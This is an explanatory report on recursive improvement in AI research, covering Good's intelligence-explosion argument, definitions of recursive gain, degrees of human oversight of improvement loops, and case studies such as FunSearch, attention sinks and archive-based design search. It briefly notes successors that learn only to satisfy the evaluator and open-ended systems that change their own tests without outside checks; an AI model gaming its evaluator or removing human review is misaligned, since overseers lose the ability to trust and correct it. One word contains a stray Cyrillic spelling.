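# Recursive improvement by human-AI teams that learn from earlier AI designs

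## The loop and the argument for it

Recursive improvement by human-AI teams is a feedback loop in artificial intelligence (AI) research. People and AI systems study what earlier AI systems produced, apply what they learn to build a better system, and then use that system in the next round of study. If each round makes the team better at the next, progress could compound. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and how quickly.

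In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes one participant, an employee of a leading AI company, who was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. A training environment is a practice task with a way of scoring attempts at it. Existing models helped write the environments, a person decided what to ask for, and later models would learn from the result. The loop is complete if a later model then writes better environments, or needs less human help to write them. The anecdote ends before that step, and most of the dispute is about what happens at that step.

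In this report, a solution is an earlier system, or any part or product of it, that others can inspect and reuse, such as an architecture, a program, a set of trained weights or a record of experiments. A successor is a later AI system built partly with lessons or components from solutions.

### How researchers build a modern AI model

Most leading AI systems rest on a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers feed it very large amounts of text and computer code, and a training program adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. *Understanding AI*, an online explainer, compares this to a program loop that shifts the weights slightly on each of many passes.

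The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers next use instruction tuning, which trains the model on many examples of tasks with correct responses, according to a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a test or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, engineers surround the model with a harness made up of the prompts, tools, stored notes and control code that let it work through a long task as an agent.

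Every stage involves choices, and research is how a team makes them well. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if worked solutions came late in pretraining. The team has to state the change exactly, write the code, and train two small models that differ only in that change. It then compares their scores and checks that a bug or chance did not cause the difference. Finally, it decides whether the effect is likely to hold in a model a thousand times larger, where a wrong decision would be expensive.

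One small study of AI researchers and engineers, summarised by Toner and colleagues, divided the job into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work. Research scientists create most of the hypotheses and design most of the experiments, while research engineers do most of the work of running them and analysing the results. The loop arises from studying other work, which now includes whatever earlier AI systems designed, wrote or logged.

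AI systems already do much of this work. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments at human direction. The companies' own figures for AI's share of the work need careful reading and are discussed later.

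### The argument in five premises

The case for compounding progress has five premises:

1. Earlier AI systems leave solutions that people or other AI systems can inspect.
2. Human-AI teams can draw lessons from those solutions that carry over to new designs.
3. The lessons yield better successors.
4. The successors make the next round of study more productive.
5. This gain outruns the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

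The argument works only if all five premises hold, and each can fail for a different reason. The rest of this report tests them against experiments, historical cases and measurements.

Code, logs and harnesses are the easiest to inspect. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that people outside a harness and the agent running in it can both read and edit it. Weights are harder to inspect because the numbers are unlabelled, though anyone who has the file can copy and run it. Outsiders also have limited access, because they see only the part of a leading company's practice that it chooses to publish.

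A solution can also work without teaching anyone anything. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words) on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Days earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that a solution would add almost no value to mathematics if an autonomous system reached it by enormous computation and out of public view. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) replies in effect that a solution's value depends on whether it gives readers methods that reduce their work on related problems, not on how much computation it took. There was some early evidence that the Navier–Stokes proof did give readers such methods. A paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the computer-checkable version of the proof, and built on it to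 prove a further result. Automated AI research has also produced the opposite outcome, which Chen and colleagues call "scientific amnesia": a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next while no knowledge of method accumulates.

The past decade's progress is encouraging for the prospect of better successors. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They attribute such gains largely to many incremental changes, and less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. That pattern suits a team that searches old experiments for small improvements. But how much "better" means depends on the evaluator, the test or judge that ranks one design above another, and a successor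 that has only learned to satisfy the evaluator will also look like progress.

A successor model can improve on its predecessor without being better at AI research. It may translate more fluently or answer customers more politely but be no more useful for designing models. Even if it programs much better, it speeds up research only to the extent that programming was slowing it down.

Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Sunehag cites, found research effort rising while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. The outcome in AI therefore depends on whether better tools speed up research more than harder problems slow it down, a balance economists summarize in a single number, the returns parameter. If the speedup is larger by a wide enough margin,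 the growth rate itself rises as capability rises. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, which in theory reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems meet friction long before that, and their growth slows into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

Participants in the Georgetown workshop who held strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and very advanced capabilities, while the other expected slower progress and a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

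### Good's argument of 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before the систems to which people now apply it existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

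The inference requires feedback, in which the products of design work improve further design work. No program has to rewrite its own code for this to happen, because the designing machine and the machine it designs can be separate, several machines can share the job, and people can carry the plans from one generation to the next.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the improvements could shrink even if each machine can design a better one. If the first step adds 10 points of ability and each later step adds half as much as the one before, every machine improves on its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good does not address this possibility in his short argument, which is why the premise about growing difficulty is needed.

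Good also started from a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. A human-AI team can begin well before such a machine exists, with a system that is strong at some research tasks and weak at others. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good credits machines with faster and more accurate routine calculation, and people with better imagination.

Later writers took the argument in two directions. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson keep the idea of full automation but drop the need for ever better chips, which sceptics often stress. They consider AI systems that handle the whole development cycle and become much more capable through software improvements alone. The engineer Eric Drexler, in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, described AI research as a set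 of fairly narrow technical tasks and argued that automating them leads to something like recursive improvement without any agent that strives to become more intelligent.

Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives the example of Theano, an early software library for deep learning. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas a training program uses to correct the weights. Theano and its successors automated that work and opened the field to far more people. Many of today's research tools are themselves AI systems, and the research they speed up improves them in turn. Drexler concludes that AI already improves recursively. That is right if the phrase means only that AI tools help people build better AI tools, but the argument that these improvements compound requires more than that.

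### Assistance, repetition and recursive gain

People use "recursive improvement" for at least three different situations. The weakest is AI assistance, such as a researcher using a coding agent to finish an experiment sooner. Some observers consider this comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which helped enormously but didn't lead to runaway progress. The second is repeated improvement, where each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The strongest is improvement that makes further improvement easier.

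Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between the last two. Suppose a team makes three successive improvements of similar size. If each takes 100 days of work, improvement repeats with the same effort each time. If they take 100, 80 and 64 days, each system has reduced the work needed for the next improvement. If they take 100, 120 and 144 days, improvement still repeats, and a company that hires fast enough may even speed up, but the help from each system doesn't fully offset the growing difficulty of the problem.

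Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the strong property a precise definition under the name recursive gain. Write w(*r*, *q*) for the least work with which system *r* can produce an improvement of size *q*, given a fixed allowance of outside information. Let *r*₀ be the older system and *r*₁ its successor. Positive recursive gain then requires two things. The older system must really have contributed, so that altering some part of *r*₀ would have changed how *r*₁ came about. And the next improvement must be cheaper for the successor:

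w(*r*₁, *q*) < w(*r*₀, *q*)

Alternatively, the successor may achieve a larger improvement than the older system could with the same work. Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is a chain of such gains over several generations, all measured with the same evaluator and the same rule for counting work.

The size *q* is relative to the system that makes the improvement. A new model may reach 90% on some test at half the old cost. That makes a fixed target cheaper to reach, but it is no evidence that the new model can improve on itself more cheaply than its predecessor could.

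Reuse alone is not enough, as one of Sunehag's examples shows. A string of zeros and ones grows by one digit at a time, and after each addition a machine must work out whether the number of ones is odd or even. A simple machine that starts afresh each time needs *n* + 1 steps for a string of *n* digits, while one that has kept its previous answer and its place needs 2. Over 100 rounds, the totals are 5,150 steps and 200. Stored work saves more and more compared with starting over, a pattern Sunehag calls cumulative deepening, yet the hundredth update takes the same two steps as the first. Much ordinary scientific progress may be similar, with each generation inheriting a great deal and reaching results that were once out of range, but finding the next result no easier.

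In another example the gain is real. A search program looks for words in an unsorted catalogue and keeps the groupings it makes as it searches. Each round makes two more words easy to find and takes less work than the round before. Undoing the first division made in one round removes the saving in the next. The cause of the gain is therefore clear, which is rare in AI research because dozens of things change between one model and the next.

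Recursive gain is also limited. If an improvement of a given size takes 100 steps, that number can be reduced at most 99 times, because a successful run takes at least one step. A longer chain of gains has to move on to larger improvements.

Improvements made by a human-AI team take both human and machine work, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 hours of human work and 200 machine-days, and the team can supply 100 of each per calendar day. The human work takes 10 days and the machine work takes 2, so the project needs at least 10 days. With the next model, the human work falls to 300 hours and the machine work rises to 500 machine-days, so the project can finish in 5 days. Progress is twice as fast even though the improvement takes more machine work, and computing power has replaced human labor as the limit. Sunehag therefore recommends accounting for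 the two kinds of work separately. If a laboratory reports only that its releases are faster, readers can't tell which kind of work became more efficient.

### Who closes the loop

How much of the loop people control is a separate question from whether it speeds up. Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by what they call the degree of loop closure, meaning who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a scoring model identifies promising changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide which changes to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

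Most of the published work has a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every category. The survey covers papers from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them posted in 2026, so it reflects current academic work well. It is a weaker guide to the most advanced work, which happens inside companies.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish between bounded and open-ended improvement. In bounded improvement, a system gets better against a fixed test that it does not control. In open-ended improvement, it also changes the test or the process by which it improves, and no outside check remains to show whether a higher score means a better system. Researchers have mostly worked where an automatic test is available. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of 45 self-improving systems with measured results. Of these, 31 had a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer.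 The other 14 relied on a looser measure, such as a reward from the environment. Many engineering tasks in AI research can be checked by machine, but the choice of which question should get the next year of a laboratory's computing budget cannot.

Human-AI teams occupy the in-the-loop and on-the-loop positions, often both in one project. For example, a team may read every change to its training code but let an automatic score choose among thousands of settings. The scale covers who validates a change against an objective, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it takes the objective itself as given. According to AISI, choosing the objective is still largely a human job.

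AISI and Scribner follow the common usage, in which recursive self-improvement means that AI systems run the whole process without human intervention. Sunehag's usage depends instead on the chain of gains, and the improving system can include the human researchers. This changes what counts as evidence, because a team with a person at every checkpoint could achieve strong recursive gain, and a fully automated laboratory could run for years without achieving any. The AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster use the term "co-improvement" for a loop deliberately designed around collaboration between people and AI.

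## How people learn from designs that machines found or trained

Progress can compound only if people learn things from earlier AI systems that help them build better ones. This often starts when someone notices that a trained network behaves in a way nobody designed, or that a machine-written program contains an unexpected pattern. Researchers then look for an explanation and test it in a small experiment. If the explanation holds up, they change the design and compare the new version with the old one.

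Any of these steps can go wrong. The oddity may be harmless, and the explanation may fit one network but no others. The small experiment may be so easy that a design passes it without being better at real work. Even when a design clearly scores higher, the reason may be something else, so careful researchers also test versions without the supposed cause.

### FunSearch and a hidden symmetry

The fullest example comes from mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs with a language model and an automatic evaluator. People give it a scoring function and a mostly complete program in which one crucial function needs improving. The language model receives two earlier versions of that function, usually good ones, and writes a new one.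 The evaluator runs the program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it in an archive with its score. The published results took on the order of a million attempts. The model's weights didn't change, so everything the system gained from round to round was in the archive.

One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which concerns a grid with *n* dimensions in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of grid points with no three on a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, because the number of possibilities soon becomes too large to check. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512, a size it reached in only 4 of 140 runs.

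The clearest example of people learning from FunSearch comes from a related problem, the growth rate of cap sets. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like *C*ⁿ as *n* increases, and mathematicians call the constant *C* the capacity. Before FunSearch, they had proved that *C* is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. To raise the lower bound, they build admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. Longer vectors can give a better bound, but they make the search much harder.

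FunSearch first found an admissible set with vectors of length 12, which raised the bound slightly. The researchers then read the program and saw that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. When they checked the set, they found that rotating the three entries in any group left it unchanged, a symmetry the problem doesn't require. They next had FunSearch search only for sets with that kind of symmetry. In such a set with vectors of length 12, one vector can determine up to 80 others. This reduced the search enough to make longer vectors feasible.

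| Search | Admissible set | Lower bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, no restriction | complete, length 12 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | complete, length 15 | 2.2195 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | partial, length 24, with 237,984 vectors | 2.2202 |

About four fifths of the improvement came after people had read the program. The differences are small but compound with each dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions the total improvement makes the guaranteed cap set about 2.7 times as large. The bound is still far below 2.756.

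The researchers could learn this because FunSearch produces programs. The set of length 24 contains more than 200,000 vectors. A person would have little chance of spotting a pattern in a list that long, but a program of a few lines generates it. FunSearch is also more likely to build on shorter programs, and its language model was trained on code that people wrote. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think both features favour symmetric solutions, which take less code to describe.

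This is good evidence that a lesson can carry over, since a pattern from length 12 worked at lengths 15 and 24. It also made the next round of search easier, at least for this problem. But the comparison wasn't controlled, and mathematicians often try symmetric constructions anyway, so someone might have imposed the restriction without seeing FunSearch's result. The discovery also didn't produce a better AI system, since the language model was no more capable at the end than at the beginning.

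The method also suits a fairly narrow range of problems. It works best when a computer can score candidates quickly, when the score shows degrees of success, and when people can isolate the part of the program that matters. Many small engineering problems in AI research meet those conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that writing a mathematical proof does not, because it's unclear how to give a half-finished proof a useful score.

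### AlphaTensor and reuse without a lesson

People can also improve on a machine's solution without learning any general principle from it. In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices and 125 for two 5 × 5 matrices. Methods that combine the entries first need fewer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 49 for 4 × 4.

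In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices to 47, and two 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*, reduced the 5 × 5 count to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and applied a series of transformations that each kept the final answer correct, until they could eliminate one multiplication.

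Kauers and Moosbauer used AlphaTensor's scheme as a starting point, but their short paper names no principle that they found in it. For 4 × 4 matrices, they started instead from the ordinary method, which uses 64 multiplications, and arrived at a scheme with 47 that was different from AlphaTensor's. AlphaTensor may still have helped by showing that 47 was possible, since people who know a target can be reached have reason to keep looking until they reach it.

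In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole lowered the record for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices to 93 multiplications, with a scheme that isn't limited to arithmetic modulo 2. They searched only among symmetric schemes, much as the FunSearch team had searched only among symmetric admissible sets. Machine learning and hand-designed search have thus each improved on the other's results.

### Attention sinks and registers

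In AI design itself, the most successful recent case began with a failure that looked like a bug. It concerns attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. A transformer has many attention heads, which do this side by side. Each head gives every available token *i* a relevance score *z*ᵢ, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into weights:

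*a*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, which are lists of numbers that carry each token's information.

*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a first-hand account from MIT HAN Lab, describes a problem Guangxuan Xiao worked on as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023. He was trying to let language models continue a conversation beyond the length of text they had trained on. Storing data on every earlier token takes too much memory, so the obvious solution was to keep data on only the recent ones. But the models began to write nonsense as soon as the first tokens dropped out. This was odd, because those tokens were often just a start marker or a word like "the".

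Xiao then plotted the attention weights in Llama-2, a Meta language model, and found that most layers put a great deal of weight on the first tokens whatever the text was about. One explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the head has to put the unused weight somewhere. The first tokens are always available, and the head learns in training to put it there. Xiao called these tokens attention sinks. Deleting them removes a large part of the sum that softmax divides by, which changes all the other weights.

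Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, turned this into a method for existing models. They kept the first four tokens permanently, along with the most recent ones, and Llama-type models then stayed stable over 4 million tokens. The team also tested a design change by training two models of 160 million weights each, identical except that one had a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model learned slightly better and needed only the sink token to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed four tokens.

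Other researchers tested the explanation more directly. They replaced softmax with functions whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and sinks didn't form.

Another group at Meta had found a similar oddity in vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) were puzzled that DINOv2, an otherwise strong image model, did badly with a method for finding objects that had worked well with its predecessor. They found that about 2% of DINOv2's tokens had values roughly ten times the usual size. Most of these tokens came from uniform background, such as sky.

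The team trained simple classifiers on the tokens to find out what they contained. A classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from an outlier. The outliers held much more information about the image as a whole. A classifier identifying car models was right 85% of the time using a single outlier token, against 11% using an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models overwrite uninformative patches and use the space to store and process information about the whole image.

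If that was right, spare tokens should remove the need to overwrite patches. The team added a few blank tokens, called registers, and discarded them at the end of the computation. The outliers disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on the ImageNet recognition test rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but its object-finding score on one standard dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4. On the same test, a second model's score rose from 11.7 to 27.1, while a third, OpenCLIP, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1.

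This case includes every step from noticing an oddity to retesting, and the later model did measurably better on the task that had exposed the problem. The mechanism was not new, though. Darcet and colleagues point out that a 2020 design called Memory Transformers had already used extra tokens to improve translation. Retraining may also be unnecessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activity in an already trained model to imitate registers.

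### Learned sinks and gates in language models

By August 2025 the idea had reached a major language model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights in which every attention head has one extra learned number, *b*, in the softmax formula:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (*b* + Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ))

Suppose an attention head has only three tokens to weigh, each with a score of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the weight, even if all three are irrelevant. With *b* = 1, each gets about 4%, and the remaining 87% is assigned to no token. The change adds one number per head. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so that comes to 2,304 numbers in a model with 117 billion.

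The model card credits earlier work on attention sinks, which makes the influence clear. It doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the extra term, so the size of the gain is unknown. MIT HAN Lab makes a reasonable guess that the term may have helped OpenAI compress the weights to about four bits each, because sinks tend to come with extreme internal values that are hard to compress well.

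Experiments with a simpler version, which fixes *b* at 1, have produced conflicting results. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a case in which this version cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. In MIT HAN Lab's experiment, a model with the same change still relied on several early tokens to stay stable.

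The best measurements come from gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and multiplies by a head's output. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that a sink works as a crude gate. If a head puts a share *s* of its weight on a sink whose value is close to zero, its output is roughly (1 − *s*) times the average over the other tokens. An explicit gate scales the output directly, without needing a sink.

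*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants, mainly in a model with 15 billion weights. The table shows some of them. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Attention on first token |
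|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| The same gate, unable to go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |

The gate on each head's output performed best and nearly eliminated the sink. It also beat enlarging the model without a gate, which added 400 million weights and reached a perplexity of 5.964. A smaller version of the gate, with a single number per head, added only 1.6 million weights and reached 5.792.

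The table also shows that removing the sink explains only part of the improvement. The gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost unchanged but achieves nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a second effect. An attention head normally applies two linear operations in a row, which are no more expressive than one, and a gate between them removes that limit. If researchers had looked only at the best version, they might have credited the whole gain to removing the sink.

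The benefit of removing it is clearest in long texts. On RULER, which tests how well models use information from long inputs, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the length the team had trained them for. When the team extended the models to 128,000 tokens with a standard technique, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Gates also made training more stable. In one setting, training the ordinary model failed at a higher learning rate, but the gated model trained normally and improved.

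It is less clear how much of the gain remains after more training. In models with 1.7 billion weights, the gate improved perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. Other training settings also changed between those runs, so they don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a gain from a short experiment will be as large in a finished product.

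Developers have nevertheless adopted these designs. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention, and MiMo-V2-Flash uses a learned term like the one in gpt-oss. Su and colleagues also note that the field has no standard test for comparing the fixes, and that developers generally have to train a model from scratch to add either one. Developers may therefore have to wait until their next full training run to apply a new lesson about attention.

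A lesson also has to be general enough to apply to the next design. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the attention sink in models like GPT-2 to three interacting parts, including how the first layer processes a token's position. Architectures that lack any one of the three still develop sinks. Someone who knew only the GPT-2 mechanism might remove one of those parts from a new model and find the sink still there. The broader idea that attention heads need a way to do nothing has been a better guide across models.

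### Induction heads, H3 and the recall tests

A discovery inside one kind of network also shaped a rival kind. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. The researchers linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input.

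At the time, several groups were looking for alternatives to attention that needed less computation. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a running summary with each token, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But these models predicted language less well than transformers did.

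In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to find out why. The first is based on induction heads. The model reads a string of letters containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again at the end, it must give the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4, *b* 3, and must answer 2 when *a* appears again. The scores below are percentages for two-layer networks.

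| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The older state space models failed the induction task, and one of them did hardly better than chance. Fu and colleagues inferred that the models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it nearly matched attention.

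The diagnosis was useful because it replaced a vague complaint, that state space models were worse at language, with something a researcher could check in a small network. Work on these tests continued after H3. Hyena, a later design that built on H3, also drew on the work on induction heads. A year after H3, *Zoology* (2023) still focused on measuring and improving recall in efficient language models, which suggests that recall remained a problem despite near-perfect scores on short strings. Such strings are much simpler than ordinary text, where a model may have to keep track of hundreds of names and facts at once.

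### Would trial and error have found the same changes?

Sceptics doubt that this kind of understanding matters much in the long run. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into AI systems. He argued that this helps for a while, but that general methods of search and learning overtake it as computing power grows. If he is right, lessons from earlier systems may bring only temporary gains.

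Some researchers make a similar criticism of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The LessWrong forum discussion *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* began with a worry that H3 showed interpretability speeding up AI progress. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. The discussion lists a few additions to neural networks that did last, including attention and skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. A commenter in *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* argued more specifically that nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution that would not have happened anyway. The commenter also warned that papers introducing a technique are weak evidence that it works.

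H3 fits the sceptics' account fairly well, because it builds in two specific abilities that people had chosen, and the best-known language models still use attention. The work on sinks fits less well. A model with 117 billion weights and two generations of Qwen models use its results, so at least some work of this kind has lasted as models have grown.

The sink fixes also differ from the designs that Sutton criticised because a register or a gate contains no human knowledge about images or language. It gives the network a cleaner way to do something it had already learned to do, and the network still learns how to use it through training. FunSearch's symmetry is closer to what Sutton criticised because people used it to restrict the search. But they found the symmetry in the search's own results and then continued the search on a larger problem, combining their insight with computing power.

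The defenders find it harder to say what would have happened anyway. Qiu and colleagues had examined an earlier design that used gates to choose between several experts, or specialised parts of a layer, and noticed that much of its benefit remained when there was only one expert to choose. So the gate itself seemed to be helping. That finding gave them a starting point, but they chose their own design by trial and error, testing many versions of the gate to find the best one. They hadn't set out to remove attention sinks, and worked out the gate's effect on them only afterwards.

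Other researchers had already arrived at gates by reasoning. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues, who were working on compression, argued that attention heads sometimes need to do nothing and that softmax makes this difficult. They proposed a gate as one solution and tested it in smaller models. Two different routes led to much the same change, so either one alone might have been enough. The same may be true of registers, because researchers had tried extra tokens in Memory Transformers before anyone explained the outliers in vision models.

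The explanations could still have saved work. Darcet and colleagues learned from them which change to try and what to measure afterwards, while the Qwen team trained dozens of large models to find its answer. None of these papers measured that saving. A fair test would be to give two teams the same computing budget and the same flawed model, share the explanation with only one team, and compare how soon each finds a fix.

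Whether more trials could replace human insight probably depends on how many options there are and how much it costs to test each one. There are only a few dozen sensible places and forms for a gate, so a well-funded laboratory can try them all, and cheaper experiments and AI agents to run them would make that even easier. But an admissible set of length 24 has far too many candidates to test on any computing budget, so more trials could not easily have replaced the symmetry that people noticed.

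## How AI systems search an archive of earlier designs

The FunSearch team had to read a program themselves to notice the symmetry in it. In newer systems, AI does this analysis too. After each experiment, a language model reads the logs, explains why the design did well or badly, and stores the explanation with the design. Later rounds can then start from either the earlier designs or the lessons drawn from them.

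### How one round works

The details vary, but a full round has seven steps:

1. A selection rule picks a parent, which is an earlier design from the archive. It usually favours high scores but gives weaker designs some chance.
2. The system retrieves lessons from its notes on past runs and, in some cases, from a library of human papers.
3. A language model reads the parent and the lessons and writes a changed version.
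4. The system runs the new version. For a network design, this means training a small model.
5. The evaluator scores the result.
6. A language model compares the result with earlier ones and writes down the likely reasons for the difference.
7. The system stores the design, the score and the notes in the archive, where later rounds can find them.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write a round as a formula:

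*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*A*ₜ, *F*(*P*(*A*ₜ)))

Here *A*ₜ is the system in round *t*, *P* proposes a candidate, *F* adds feedback on it, and *R* selects what to keep. In the simplest systems, each version replaces the last, forming a chain. With an archive, versions can branch like a tree, so the search can go back to an old design when a newer line stops improving.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an archive affects what a system tries next. It prints part of the memory an agent built up while learning to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. Generation 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted only a quarter of the papers. Generation 64 was right 61% of the time and accepted about half. The agent recorded that generation 55 was too harsh and generation 64 better balanced, and that a new version should combine the critical reasoning of 55 with the balance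 of 64. The next change overshot, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. The agent then wrote explicit grounds for rejection, added numerical thresholds, made rejection the default for borderline papers, and aimed to reject 55–65% of papers. Without the archive, it would have known that 52% was a poor score but not how much stricter to become.

### From short programs to whole architectures

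AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, runs this kind of search on computer programs. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with improving on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and with progress on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It also improved the scheduling of work in data centres and FlashAttention, low-level code that computes attention. These last two results matter most for recursive improvement, because both can lower the cost of training and running AI systems. But each AlphaEvolve trial usually changes only one function or a short stretch of code, and is scored quickly.

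Designing a network is slower because every trial requires training a model. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new forms of linear attention, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The system started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers, and a library of about 150 entries that summarised about 100 papers.

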